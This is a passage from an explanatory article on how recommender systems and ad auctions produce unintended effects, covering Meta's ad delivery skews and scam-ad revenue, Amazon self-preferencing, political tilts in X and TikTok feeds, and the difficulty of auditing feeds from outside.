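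The findings were still preliminary as of 24 November, according to Infobae. TikTok can examine the file, reply in writing and offer changes before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

### Do people simply want to watch this?

A common reply is that people watch extreme videos because they want to, and would find them without a recommender. This is largely right for political videos on YouTube. The browsing panel and the counterfactual bots support it, and so does *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023), which used browser data from 1,181 Americans. Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on measures of racial and gender resentment. Many of them subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Non-subscribers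 rarely saw recommendations for these channels and rarely followed the ones they saw.

Demand explains less about how viewers acquired their taste for this material. A subscription in 2020 might result from a recommendation in 2016, and none of these studies goes back far enough to rule that out for each viewer. Subscribing also leads YouTube to recommend more of the channel's videos, so the recommender may still influence what subscribers watch.

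The reply that feeds are only meeting demand is much weaker for TikTok. It relies on viewing time as evidence of what people want, but a distressed person may watch a distressing video to the end without wanting another. Pressing "not interested" is better evidence. If the feed keeps supplying a subject after someone has asked for less of it, demand is a poor explanation, so the Commission's claim about the button is important. People who try to reset their feeds are also not asking for more of the same, and New York alleges that in three experiments in 2023 TikTok gave some of them a version of the refresh tool that did nothing. People were allegedly assigned to that version more than 63,000 times in all, though some may have been counted twice.

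An official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without personalisation. This is weak evidence that users want what the personalised feed shows them, because many may not know that the other feed exists, and someone can want a personalised feed without wanting one full of videos about despair.

The experiment on 15 million Americans could separate the effect of what users wanted from the effect of what TikTok recommended far better than any outside study. If TikTok chose the unprotected users at random, their preferences were, on average, the same as everyone else's. Any difference in how many sad videos the two groups watched would then come from the ranking, and TikTok could calculate that difference.

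## What unintended effects arise in advertising and shopping?

Recommenders also determine which advertisements people see and which products an online shop lists first. Their scores directly include money, either the advertiser's bid or the shop's profit on a sale. A job ad can then reach mostly men even though the advertiser wanted to reach everyone, and a shop's ranking can favour the shop's own products even though nobody designed it to.

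### How an ad reaches someone

An advertiser on Facebook supplies the ad, a budget, a goal such as clicks, and a target audience, which might be every adult in a country. Most budgets are far too small to reach everyone in that audience, so Facebook chooses which of them see the ad.

It chooses by auction. Whenever there is room for an ad on someone's screen, the ads aimed at that person compete, and the one with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula used by Meta, which owns Facebook:

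total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a given user will do what the advertiser wants. If two ads have the same quality score, a bid of 20 cents a click with a 2% chance of a click (an expected 0.4 cents per showing) beats a bid of 30 cents with a 1% chance (0.3 cents). Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta bid for them, and Meta does not tell them what it bid for each user.

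An ad's audience depends partly on what other advertisers will pay to reach each person and on how Meta expects that person to respond. Either factor can skew the audience without the advertiser knowing.

### A careers ad that reached more men

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) placed the same Facebook ad in 191 countries and targeted it at all adults. The ad offered information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was widest between the ages of 25 and 54.

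Women clicked on 0.167% of showings and men on 0.131%, so a lack of interest among women does not seem to explain the gap. Women were not scarce on Facebook either, and the gap had no clear relation to women's education, employment or legal equality in each country.

However, Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click for women than for men. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that retailers compete harder for women's attention because women do more of the household shopping. In data from one retailer, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to add something to their baskets.

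A small auction reproduces the result. Its click rates and 20-cent bid are close to the study's, but the rival offers are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Value of 1,000 showings to the careers ad, at 20 cents a click | 26 cents | 34 cents |
| Best rival offer for 1,000 showings, equally likely to be anywhere in the range | 0–50 cents | 0–80 cents |
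| Auctions won out of 1,000 | 520 | 425 |

The ad offers more for women than for men, and still appears 22% more often to men.

The careers site paid an average of 12 cents a click for both sexes. This is consistent with women costing more to reach, because the average leaves out the more expensive showings to women, which the ad lost at auction. In the example, if the winner of each auction pays the best rival offer, the advertiser pays an average of 13 cents per 1,000 showings to men and 17 cents per 1,000 to women, which comes to 10 cents a click for both.

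Lambrecht and Tucker could not see rivals' bids, and they call their evidence on price suggestive. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) supports it with a later test, which ran one ad with daily budgets from 1 to 50 dollars. The ad's audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. In the example above, a bid of 50 cents a click would win every auction for both sexes.

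The advertiser wanted to reach women, but someone who saw only the final audience could not tell this case from one in which the advertiser had tried to avoid them. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to even out the numbers by running a separate campaign for each sex, but Facebook rejected this under an anti-discrimination rule against aiming job ads at one sex.

### Job and housing ads

Ali and colleagues advertised eleven types of job at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, and found that the ads reached very different people. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Competition on price cannot explain these differences, because it affects every ad with the same target and budget in the same way.

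The ads differed only in their content and the page they linked to, so the likely cause is Facebook's prediction of who would respond. To test whether Facebook's software was classifying the pictures, the researchers made some of them 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the image data were still in the file. Among American users in general, the audience was about 58% male for ads with hidden pictures of stereotypically male subjects and 44% male for ads with stereotypically female ones. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have classified them.

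Such predictions may be right on average. Men may well be more likely to click on an ad for lumberjack jobs, and a system built to get clicks will then show it to men. A woman who would have applied never sees the ad, so she misses the chance to apply and leaves no click that might correct the prediction.

Ali and colleagues found racial skew in housing ads too. With the same targeting, some ads went to an audience that was over 72% Black and others to one that was only 51% Black. They tested a small set of ads and do not claim to know how job or housing ads are delivered in general. But their experiments provided some evidence that Facebook's delivery system created discrimination. The company had said there was "no evidence" of this when the US housing department sued it in 2019.

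### Meta's correction and its side effects

In June 2022 Meta settled a US Justice Department case about housing ads. It paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the audience of each housing ad more closely match the people eligible to see it.

Variance here means the share of an ad's showings that would have to move between groups to match that baseline. If women should receive 50% of the showings and actually receive 60%, the variance is 10%. VRS measures this while the ad runs, then raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, Meta must keep the variance below 10% for sex in 91.7% of ads and for race in 81%. The Justice Department said a court would oversee compliance until 27 June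 2026.

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside by running 36 pairs of ads. The ads in each pair were identical, except that the researchers declared one to be a housing ad, which switches VRS on. They used half of the pairs to measure racial variance. In all 18, it was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. Most ads had little variance by sex even without VRS.

This result is favourable to VRS, but the researchers had no access to Meta's baseline. They estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that had gone through VRS, which made those ads likely to look close to the baseline. The test shows clearly that VRS made the audiences of different ads more alike, but it is weaker evidence that those audiences matched the people eligible to see the ads.

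Ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both groups compared saw the ad less often. Fairness improved partly because the better-served group saw the ad less, which didn't benefit the other group. Imana and colleagues think these losses were avoidable, since splitting an ad's budget between groups reached more people in every group at a lower cost than VRS.

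The settlement's wording leaves other gaps. It counts showings rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance. It also counts every ad equally, regardless of size. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the race target while leaving most showings uncorrected, though the researchers do not say that it does this.

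Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. The hair-product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without VRS, 55–60% when the researchers declared it a job or credit ad, and about 43% when they declared it a housing ad. The test covered only one ad, but it suggests that the voluntary version changes an ad's audience much less than the housing version does.

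### Scam advertising

An ad auction that favours showing ads to the people most likely to respond will do this for scam ads too. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* described internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or 16 billion dollars, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. One document estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, every day. Reuters put Meta's revenue from these higher-risk ads at about 7 billion dollars a year.

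Meta banned advertisers only if it was at least 95% certain that they were fraudsters, according to the trade publication PPC Land. It charged other suspects higher prices, which it called a "penalty bid". A lower threshold would remove more fraudsters but also more honest businesses. Suppose Meta's software gives each of 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being a fraudster, and is right on average. Banning them all would remove 90 fraudsters and ten honest businesses, while the 95% rule keeps all 100. Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, a reprint of the investigation, describes the higher price as a way to discourage fraudsters. It presumably discourages some, but Meta also earns more from any who pay it.

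Ars Technica's *Bombshell report exposes how Meta relied on scam ad profits* (2025) reports that Meta's platforms targeted scam ads at the users most likely to click on them. The ordinary auction formula is enough to produce this, without any rule for finding people who fall for scams. Suppose a scammer bids 50 cents a click, and a user's clicks on earlier scams raise her predicted chance of clicking from 1% to 3%. The ad's value for her rises from 0.5 to 1.5 cents, so it now beats honest ads it used to lose to.

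An outside count of scam ads would show that this happens, but the documents also show what Meta knew or decided about it. One from 2025 described "revenue guardrails" that limited how much income the company would give up when it blocked ads that broke its rules, according to 2LT, an Australian radio station's website. According to an online summary of *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, internal memos forecast fines of up to 1 billion dollars, far less than the revenue from such ads. The targeting may have begun as a side effect, but if the documents are accurate, Meta knowingly kept many of the scam ads.

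Meta disputes this. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the documents "present a selective view", and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. That fall is encouraging, but it could also mean that fewer people bother to report. The documents are internal to Meta, but readers have seen only the parts that reporters chose to describe. 2LT also reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining ads for financial scams on Meta's platforms. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters later won a Pulitzer Prize for their reporting on Meta, which included this investigation.

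### Shops that favour their own goods

Ranking by expected profit can put the less popular item first, as in the earlier example of commissions. If a shop also sells its own brands, the item ranked first may be the shop's own product. As an invented example, suppose the shop ranks two packs of batteries this way, each priced at 10 dollars.

| | Rival brand | Shop's own brand |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a sale in the second position | 6% | 4% |
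| Shop's profit on a sale | $1.50 | $4.00 |
| Expected profit per showing | 9 cents | 16 cents |

The shop's own brand comes first, but the formula has no term for who owns the brand. It would rank an outside supplier's product just as highly if the shop made a margin of 4 dollars on it.

Removing profit from the ranking formula might not stop a shop from favouring its own brand. Suppose the top position doubles the chance of a sale. After a year, 8% of customers who saw the shop's own brand in first place have bought it, against 6% for the rival in second place. A new model that ranks purely by predicted sales, without correcting for position, will keep the own brand on top, even though its engineers could truthfully say that profit plays no part in the ranking.

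A manager who wanted to promote the shop's own brands could get the same ranking by adding a secret bonus for them, or by choosing profit as the objective and saying nothing. Customers would see the same page in each case. If managers chose profit without thinking about own brands, the effect would be unintended but easy to foresee.

In the best-known audit of Amazon, it is hard to tell intended effects from unintended ones. In 2021 The Markup, an American news organisation, examined several thousand popular searches and reported that Amazon often placed its own brands and exclusive products above competitors with better ratings. Amazon denied favouring its brands in search results and said that some of the listings were separate promotional placements. A space reserved for Amazon's own brands is clearly deliberate, but elsewhere on the page a high position could result from an explicit boost,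 the product's profitability, or sales that earlier high positions had helped to produce.

Competition authorities can demand the internal records that would distinguish between these explanations. The US Federal Trade Commission and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023, alleging among other things that it biased search results towards its own products. Amazon denies breaking the law, and the judge scheduled the trial for February 2027. In Europe, Amazon ended an investigation in 2022 by promising, among other things, to treat all sellers equally when choosing which offer to feature on a product's page. Regulators can check whether Amazon keeps such a promise without having to prove what it intended.

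## Why do feeds favour one political side, and does it change opinions?

Most measurements of Twitter, X and TikTok have found that their recommenders give right-leaning material more reach than a neutral baseline would. This is the opposite of the claim that social media platforms censor conservatives, which the US Federal Trade Commission began investigating under the second Trump administration. But in 2023 a team at NYU Abu Dhabi found that YouTube's political recommendations leaned left in the United States.

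A tilt does not prove that anyone wanted it, and a tilted feed may not change what people think.

### Tilts on Twitter, X and TikTok

Twitter made the largest measurement itself, before Elon Musk bought the company. In an experiment covering about 2 million users, it had randomly kept some people on a chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, a team of Twitter staff and academics, used this experiment and reported in 2022 that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Ranking also favoured right-leaning news sources, but they found no evidence that it amplified extreme groups. Because users were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that ranking caused the tilt, but it does not show why.

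In *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) used a different baseline. They set up two accounts on X that followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. Every half hour for four weeks in January 2025, they recorded the first 35 posts in each account's default feed. They then compared how often each party's politicians appeared with how much those politicians posted.

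| Party | Share of politicians' posts | Share of politicians' appearances in the feed | Appearances relative to posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% | 7.6 |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | 0.2 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 12.5% | 1% | 0.1 |
| CDU (centre-right) | 13.5% | 9.9% | 0.7 |
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% | 2.5 |

The AfD appeared most often, but the left-wing BSW gained three times as much relative to how much it posted. These figures fit a tilt towards populists better than a tilt to the right. However, most posts in the feed came from people other than these politicians, and the right dominated among those posts. The four accounts that appeared most belonged to Musk, the American far-right broadcaster Alex Jones and two AfD politicians. The two test accounts had nearly identical feeds, so the study in effect describes what X showed one user.

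*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with sock-puppet accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Most of the accounts first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days watching whatever the For You feed played. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more material from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

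These seem to be differences in percentage points. According to *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's account of the project, anti-Democratic videos came up 14.2% of the time for Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos came up 5.8% of the time for Republican accounts. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of those TikTok recommended, although they found a similar partisan mix in a sample of the rest.

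There are four common explanations for why a feed favours one political side: the operator intervened, that side posts more provocative material, opponents' hostile replies push its posts up the ranking, or the feed reflects whom people follow. All four can be true at once.

### Did the owners intervene?

The tilt that Huszár and colleagues measured existed before Musk owned Twitter, so he cannot have caused it, though he could have added to it since.

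In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl had reached more people than one by Musk, and that Twitter's engineers then multiplied the ranking of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk called the article bogus. Milli and colleagues happened to be collecting their participants' ranked and chronological feeds from 11 to 27 February, a period that included the Super Bowl on the 12th.

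Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues reanalysed those feeds in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025). They matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 saw each account. Musk appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. Popularity alone does not seem to explain this, since other widely followed accounts lost reach when feeds were ranked. Biden's official account went from 74 feeds to 68, and the New York Times appeared in 33 fewer. The code that Twitter published the following month contained a label for Musk's posts, but Efstratiou and colleagues think it was probably for testing and monitoring.

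Musk's attention may have helped other conservatives, which a boost to his own posts would not do by itself. Accounts he had replied to or reposted since buying Twitter gained more reach from the ranker than similar accounts he had ignored, and this was the strongest positive association in the analysis. He had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts in the sample, about twice as many as expected if he had chosen accounts without regard to politics, and 28 left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected. This does not prove that his replies caused the gain, since he may have replied to accounts that were already becoming popular.

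In a 2024 working paper, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic reported that the reach of Musk's posts jumped in July 2024. Prama and colleagues cite this as a sign that X had changed the algorithm to promote him. The timing is consistent with an intervention, but also with Musk's public endorsement of Donald Trump that month. An endorsement like that attracts replies and reposts, which lead a ranker to show posts to more people without any change to its code.

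Germany provides a clearer example of how an owner can change what a feed shows just by posting. On 20 December 2024 Musk wrote that "only the AfD can save Germany", and he later promoted the party's leader, Alice Weidel. In January, AfD posts received about twice as much engagement as they had from mid-November to mid-December. Some of that increase would have happened anyway because of the election campaign. But a ranker that learns from engagement will rank AfD posts higher when his followers react to them.

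TikTok's staff have also chosen some of what people see. In January 2023 Forbes reported that employees of TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance, could push selected videos into people's feeds until they reached a set number of views. The company called this "heating", and heated videos made up 1–2% of daily views, according to an internal document. Forbes described mainly commercial uses, such as winning over influencers and brands. Staff could use heating to favour a party, but that is not evidence that they did. The NYU Abu Dhabi team say they cannot tell whether the tilt they measured came from deliberate design, from the system's response to the videos available, or from both.

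In January 2026, a mostly American-owned joint venture took over TikTok's American service, with ByteDance keeping just under 20%. The venture said it would retrain the recommender on American users' data, and that Oracle, one of its investors, would be responsible for securing the system. Retraining could change the feed's politics even if the code stays the same. The audit by Ibrahim and colleagues ended in November 2024, so it cannot show which way the retrained system leans.

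### Does one side post more provocative material?

A ranker that rewards conflict will favour whichever side posts more of it, even if the ranker has no information about parties. To test this, Efstratiou and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each tweet was "stirring up conflict". On average, the model labelled 30% of tweets from right-leaning accounts this way, compared with 22% from left-leaning accounts and 12% from neutral ones. Accounts that posted more such tweets gained reach in the ranked feed, while accounts that posted more about politics in general lost reach.

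When the researchers then compared accounts with the same posting style, type of verification and attention from Musk, right-leaning accounts no longer did better than neutral ones. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts gained reach because of how they behaved and because Musk noticed them, not necessarily because of their politics.

That conclusion is only partly convincing. Left-leaning accounts still lost reach relative to neutral ones, so the comparison did not explain the whole gap between left and right. And if Musk's attention was one way the platform favoured the right, adjusting for it removes part of the bias from the result without showing that there was none.

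The difference in provocation also looks too small to explain the tilt on its own. The table compares the accounts participants followed with the accounts that appeared in their ranked feeds.

| Participants | Right-leaning share of accounts followed | Right-leaning share of accounts in the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 7% | 14% |
| Independents | 22% | 29% |
| Republicans | 50% | 57% |

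Independents followed about 73 right-leaning accounts for every 100 left-leaning ones, but their feeds contained 120 for every 100, so the ratio of right to left rose by more than 60%. Of the right's tweets, 30% stirred up conflict, compared with 22% of the left's. A ranker that showed only those tweets would have raised the ratio by about 36%. The comparison is rough, because the averages hide a few extremely provocative accounts and the model assessed only text, but it suggests that something besides conflict also favoured the right.

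One possible reason is the way the ranker treats news. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts in both of X's feeds from several hundred American users in 2023. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one. Liberal outlets fell from 8.5% to 3.7%, and conservative outlets from 3.2% to 1.3%. Both lost between 55% and 60% of their share, but liberal outlets had more posts to begin with, so the left lost more posts. Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts lost reach if they posted many links to other websites, as news organisations do. A rule against links, perhaps meant only to keep people on the site, could therefore shift a feed to the right.

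The tilt on X is also easy to overstate. Gauthier and colleagues classed 14.6% of posts in the chronological feed as conservative, compared with 17.1% in the ranked feed. The liberal share rose from 32% to 33%, so liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by nearly two to one in the ranked feed.

The German results fit this explanation only partly. AfD posts received more likes and reposts than other parties' posts, but BSW posts did not stand out, although BSW gained most relative to how much it posted. When Prama and colleagues controlled for views, likes, reposts, quotes and replies, posts from both parties still appeared more often than expected. However, their model explained only 7% of the variation in how often a post appeared, and party accounted for about one of those seven percentage points. The model also used public counts of reactions, not X's predictions for each user.

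Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones attracted more engagement during the campaign. Both Republican and Democratic test accounts received more attacks on the other party than praise for their own. But popularity does not seem to explain why Republican material did better. In the draft of their TikTok audit, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) simulated feeds from the same videos, giving each video a chance proportional to its likes, shares, followers or some similar measure. None of the 48 versions they tried came close to the real tilt, and most leaned towards the Democrats.

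Those 48 versions all used figures that outsiders can see. They left out watch time, which TikTok's ranker relies on heavily but TikTok does not publish. If people watched angry Republican videos to the end without liking them, the imaginary feeds would not have reflected it.

The accounts' training may also have contributed. The researchers matched Republican and Democratic channels by popularity, but the Republican ones were more often independent creators and the Democratic ones more often officeholders. The system may have learned that the Republican accounts liked political influencers and the Democratic accounts liked official speeches, and there are probably more influencer videos than official speeches to recommend.

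### Do hostile replies from the other side lift posts?

Epstein and colleagues found that Democrats on X tend to reply to posts that go against their values. X's formula gave replies a high weight, so a Democrat who argues with conservatives could receive more conservative posts.

If this were the main cause, the tilt should be much larger in Democrats' feeds. In the table above, the right-leaning share rose by a similar amount for all three groups, six or seven percentage points. Right-leaning accounts appeared twice as often in Democrats' feeds as the accounts they followed would suggest, and only 13% more often in Republicans', but Democrats followed very few such accounts to begin with. A few months later, Gauthier and colleagues found a bigger difference between Democrats and everyone else. The conservative share of political posts was 3.9 points higher in the ranked feed for Democrats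 and 1.8 points higher for everyone else, so replies may explain part of the tilt.

Accounts that never reply to anyone also get a politically tilted feed. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025), automated accounts read Twitter twice a day around the American midterm elections of November 2022. They followed people but never liked, posted or replied, and the ranker still moved their feeds slightly to the right. The accounts' own arguments cannot have caused this shift, but other people's might have, since the model learns from everyone's replies.

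Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this second effect on TikTok by classifying up to 200 comments on each political video. Democrats wrote 10.3% of the comments on Republican videos, and Republicans wrote 13.4% of those on Democratic videos, a difference that could easily be chance. Videos with more comments from opponents tended to reach the opposing side more often, so hostile comments probably help some posts to spread. But after the researchers allowed for this, Democratic accounts were still 2.8 times as likely as Republican ones to receive a video from the other side, so hostile comments do not explain the gap.

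### Does the feed just reflect whom people follow?

Whom people follow has a much larger effect on the politics of their feeds than the ranker does. Duskin and colleagues started their accounts from Democratic or Republican Senate candidates and expanded each account's follow list using either Twitter's suggestions or the people its existing contacts reposted. They then scored the authors in each feed from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The feeds of accounts with right-leaning networks were 1.54 points further right than those of accounts with left-leaning networks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved the average by 0.12 points.

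Whom people follow explains why their feeds differ from each other, but not why the ranked feed is further right than the chronological one, since both feeds belong to the same person with the same network. A separate 2024 audit of X by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara found a small lean to the right even in the feeds of accounts that followed nobody.

The ranker's effect can also depend on the account's network. In the midterm study, accounts with right-leaning networks saw a false or unsupported election rumour in 14% of their sessions with the chronological feed and 28% with the ranked one. Accounts with left-leaning networks rarely saw these rumours in either feed. An auditor who tested only one kind of account and generalised from it would have been wrong about the other.

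The ranker also influences whom people follow, which turns out to matter for political opinions too.

### An experiment on opinions

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether X's ranked feed changes opinions. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users. About three quarters said they normally used the ranked feed, which is the default, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed surveys both before and after this period.

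The design amounts to two experiments, one testing the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who began on the chronological feed, and the other testing the effect of turning it off for people who began on the ranked feed.

| | Began chronological and stayed | Began chronological, switched to ranked | Began ranked and stayed | Began ranked, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
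| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Consider the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Hold anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. They became more critical of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, more opposed to the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, and more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration, inflation and crime. An index of all the policy and news questions rose by 0.12 standard deviations. That is a small effect by the usual rule of thumb, but it means that about one person in 18 came to consider the investigations unacceptable because of the switch.

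Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. This half of the experiment had about 3,800 people, three times as many as the other half, so a lack of participants doesn't explain the result.

People changed their minds about issues in the news, but the researchers found no effect in either direction on partisanship or affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the opposing party). The change seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats, although the sample was too small to be sure.

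### Why didn't switching it off reverse the effect?

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranker introduces people to accounts that they then keep following. The researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Those who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. People who switched the ranker off did not drop the accounts they already followed.

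Posts from newly followed accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. At the end of the experiment, conservative accounts would have supplied about 24% of the posts in the chronological feeds of participants who had spent the seven weeks on the ranked feed, compared with 15% for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who switched back to the chronological feed would keep seeing the extra conservative posts. The exact size of the rise is uncertain, because the figures come from the few participants who ran the researchers' browser extension at the end.

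The figures in the table fit this account. After seven weeks, people who switched to the ranked feed held much the same views on Zelensky as people who had used it all along. If most of the effect appears within weeks and then lasts, turning the feed off after years of use is too late to prevent it.

But the two groups may also have differed from the start. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for these differences. They could not adjust for personality, and they concede that people who like to control their feed might also react differently to what it shows them.

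The experiment does not isolate the effect of the political tilt either. The ranked feed also got people to use X more, and showed them more posts from activists and less news. Some of the change in opinion might come from seeing less news or spending more time on X. Separating these causes would require testing a ranked feed without the tilt.

### The Facebook experiments and hostile posts

Before this experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the switch had no detectable effect on their attitudes or on polarisation. Researchers still argue over whether Facebook's emergency measures during that election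 distorted part of the study.

Gauthier and colleagues found no change in users' political opinions when they switched off X's algorithm, and the Meta researchers found none when they switched off Facebook's and Instagram's. The Meta study tested only what happens when people who have used these algorithms for years stop, so it doesn't show that the algorithms never influenced anyone. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for Facebook users, few of whom would have spent recent years on a chronological feed.

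Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely reveal more, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. In 2018, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised in their political views. In 2020, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The lack of any effect on affective polarisation is harder to explain. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are too rigid to change in a few weeks. But in an experiment on X during the 2024 campaign, published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues changed them in ten days. Their browser extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down people's feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts made people warmer towards the other party and seeing more made them colder,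 by about two points on a 100-point scale.

A better explanation may be that the two experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues singled out the posts most likely to make people dislike their opponents. Switching between X's own feeds changes nearly everything at once, and much of what the ranked feed adds is entertainment, which made up 52% of its posts and 42% of those in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues found more hostility in the ranked feed, but perhaps not enough to change how people felt about the other party. If so, an operator could reduce hostility between parties by demoting a fairly narrow set of posts, while switching to a chronological feed would do little.

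X has since replaced the ranker that Gauthier and colleagues studied with the Grok-based system it published in 2026. The new system's political tilt could be larger, smaller or in the other direction, and the 2023 results do not show which. But the new system still draws on the accounts people follow, so if someone followed a conservative activist in 2023 because the old ranker recommended him, that follow will still affect what the new system shows them.

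## Why is it hard for outsiders to audit a feed?

An auditor outside the company can see what a feed shows and sometimes what people do next, but usually not which posts the ranker passed over, what it predicted about them, or what the operator's own tests found. Each audit method recovers a different part of this information, so two careful studies of one feed can reach opposite conclusions.

### What each method can show

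The Ada Lovelace Institute's guide for regulators, *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), describes several of the methods in the table below. The table also includes donated data, re-ranking extensions and experiments run with the platform.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Staged accounts | How the system responds to behaviour the auditor controls | How many real people behave that way |
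| Donated data (users hand over their own viewing records) | What real people saw, including on phones | What else the ranker could have shown them |
| Browser extension that records | The ranked feed beside a chronological one for the same person | What people see in phone apps |
| Browser extension that re-ranks | How a person reacts when certain posts move up or down | What would happen if everyone's feed changed |
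| Surveys | What people want, feel and believe | What they really saw, or what caused their answers |
| Experiments run with the platform | The effect of a different ranker on thousands or millions of users | Anything the operator declines to test |

Researchers often combine methods. Milli and colleagues, for example, recorded two feeds with a browser extension and surveyed people about what they thought of them. Phones remain hard to audit with browser tools, and in 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute knew of such audits only on desktop computers. Records donated by users cover phones, but the volunteers may not be typical, and the operator decides what the records contain.

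*Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) argued that no outside method properly tested whether a recommender causes an effect, and that governments should ask companies to run the experiments. Later work has weakened the first claim. Without X's help, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned people to X's two feeds, and Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the posts in people's feeds. But both teams could test only what X's settings or a browser allowed, so neither could have tried a ranker trained on a different objective.

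### One feed, three answers

Measuring amplification means comparing what a feed shows with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the result. For example, if a party's posts fill 12% of a user's ranked feed, they are amplified relative to a baseline of 10% but reduced relative to a baseline of 15%.

| Baseline | Party's share of the baseline | Ratio (12% ÷ baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| All posts by accounts the user follows | 10% | 1.2 |
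| The chronological feed the user would have seen | 8% | 1.5 |
| Votes at the last election | 16% | 0.75 |

Using correct calculations, an auditor could report that the feed amplifies the party by a fifth, amplifies it by half, or under-represents it by a quarter.

The first two baselines differ because users don't read everything. If the party's politicians post in the morning and the user opens the app at night, newer posts will have pushed many of theirs further down than the user scrolls. The vote share differs because a party's voters may post less than other people or follow fewer politicians.

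The chronological feed is the best of the three baselines for finding out what the ranker changed for this user today. It is of little use for judging whether parties get fair exposure, and someone who cares about that might prefer the vote share. But to match the vote share, a ranker would have to double the party's presence relative to the chronological feed, and an auditor using that feed as the baseline would call this a strong bias.

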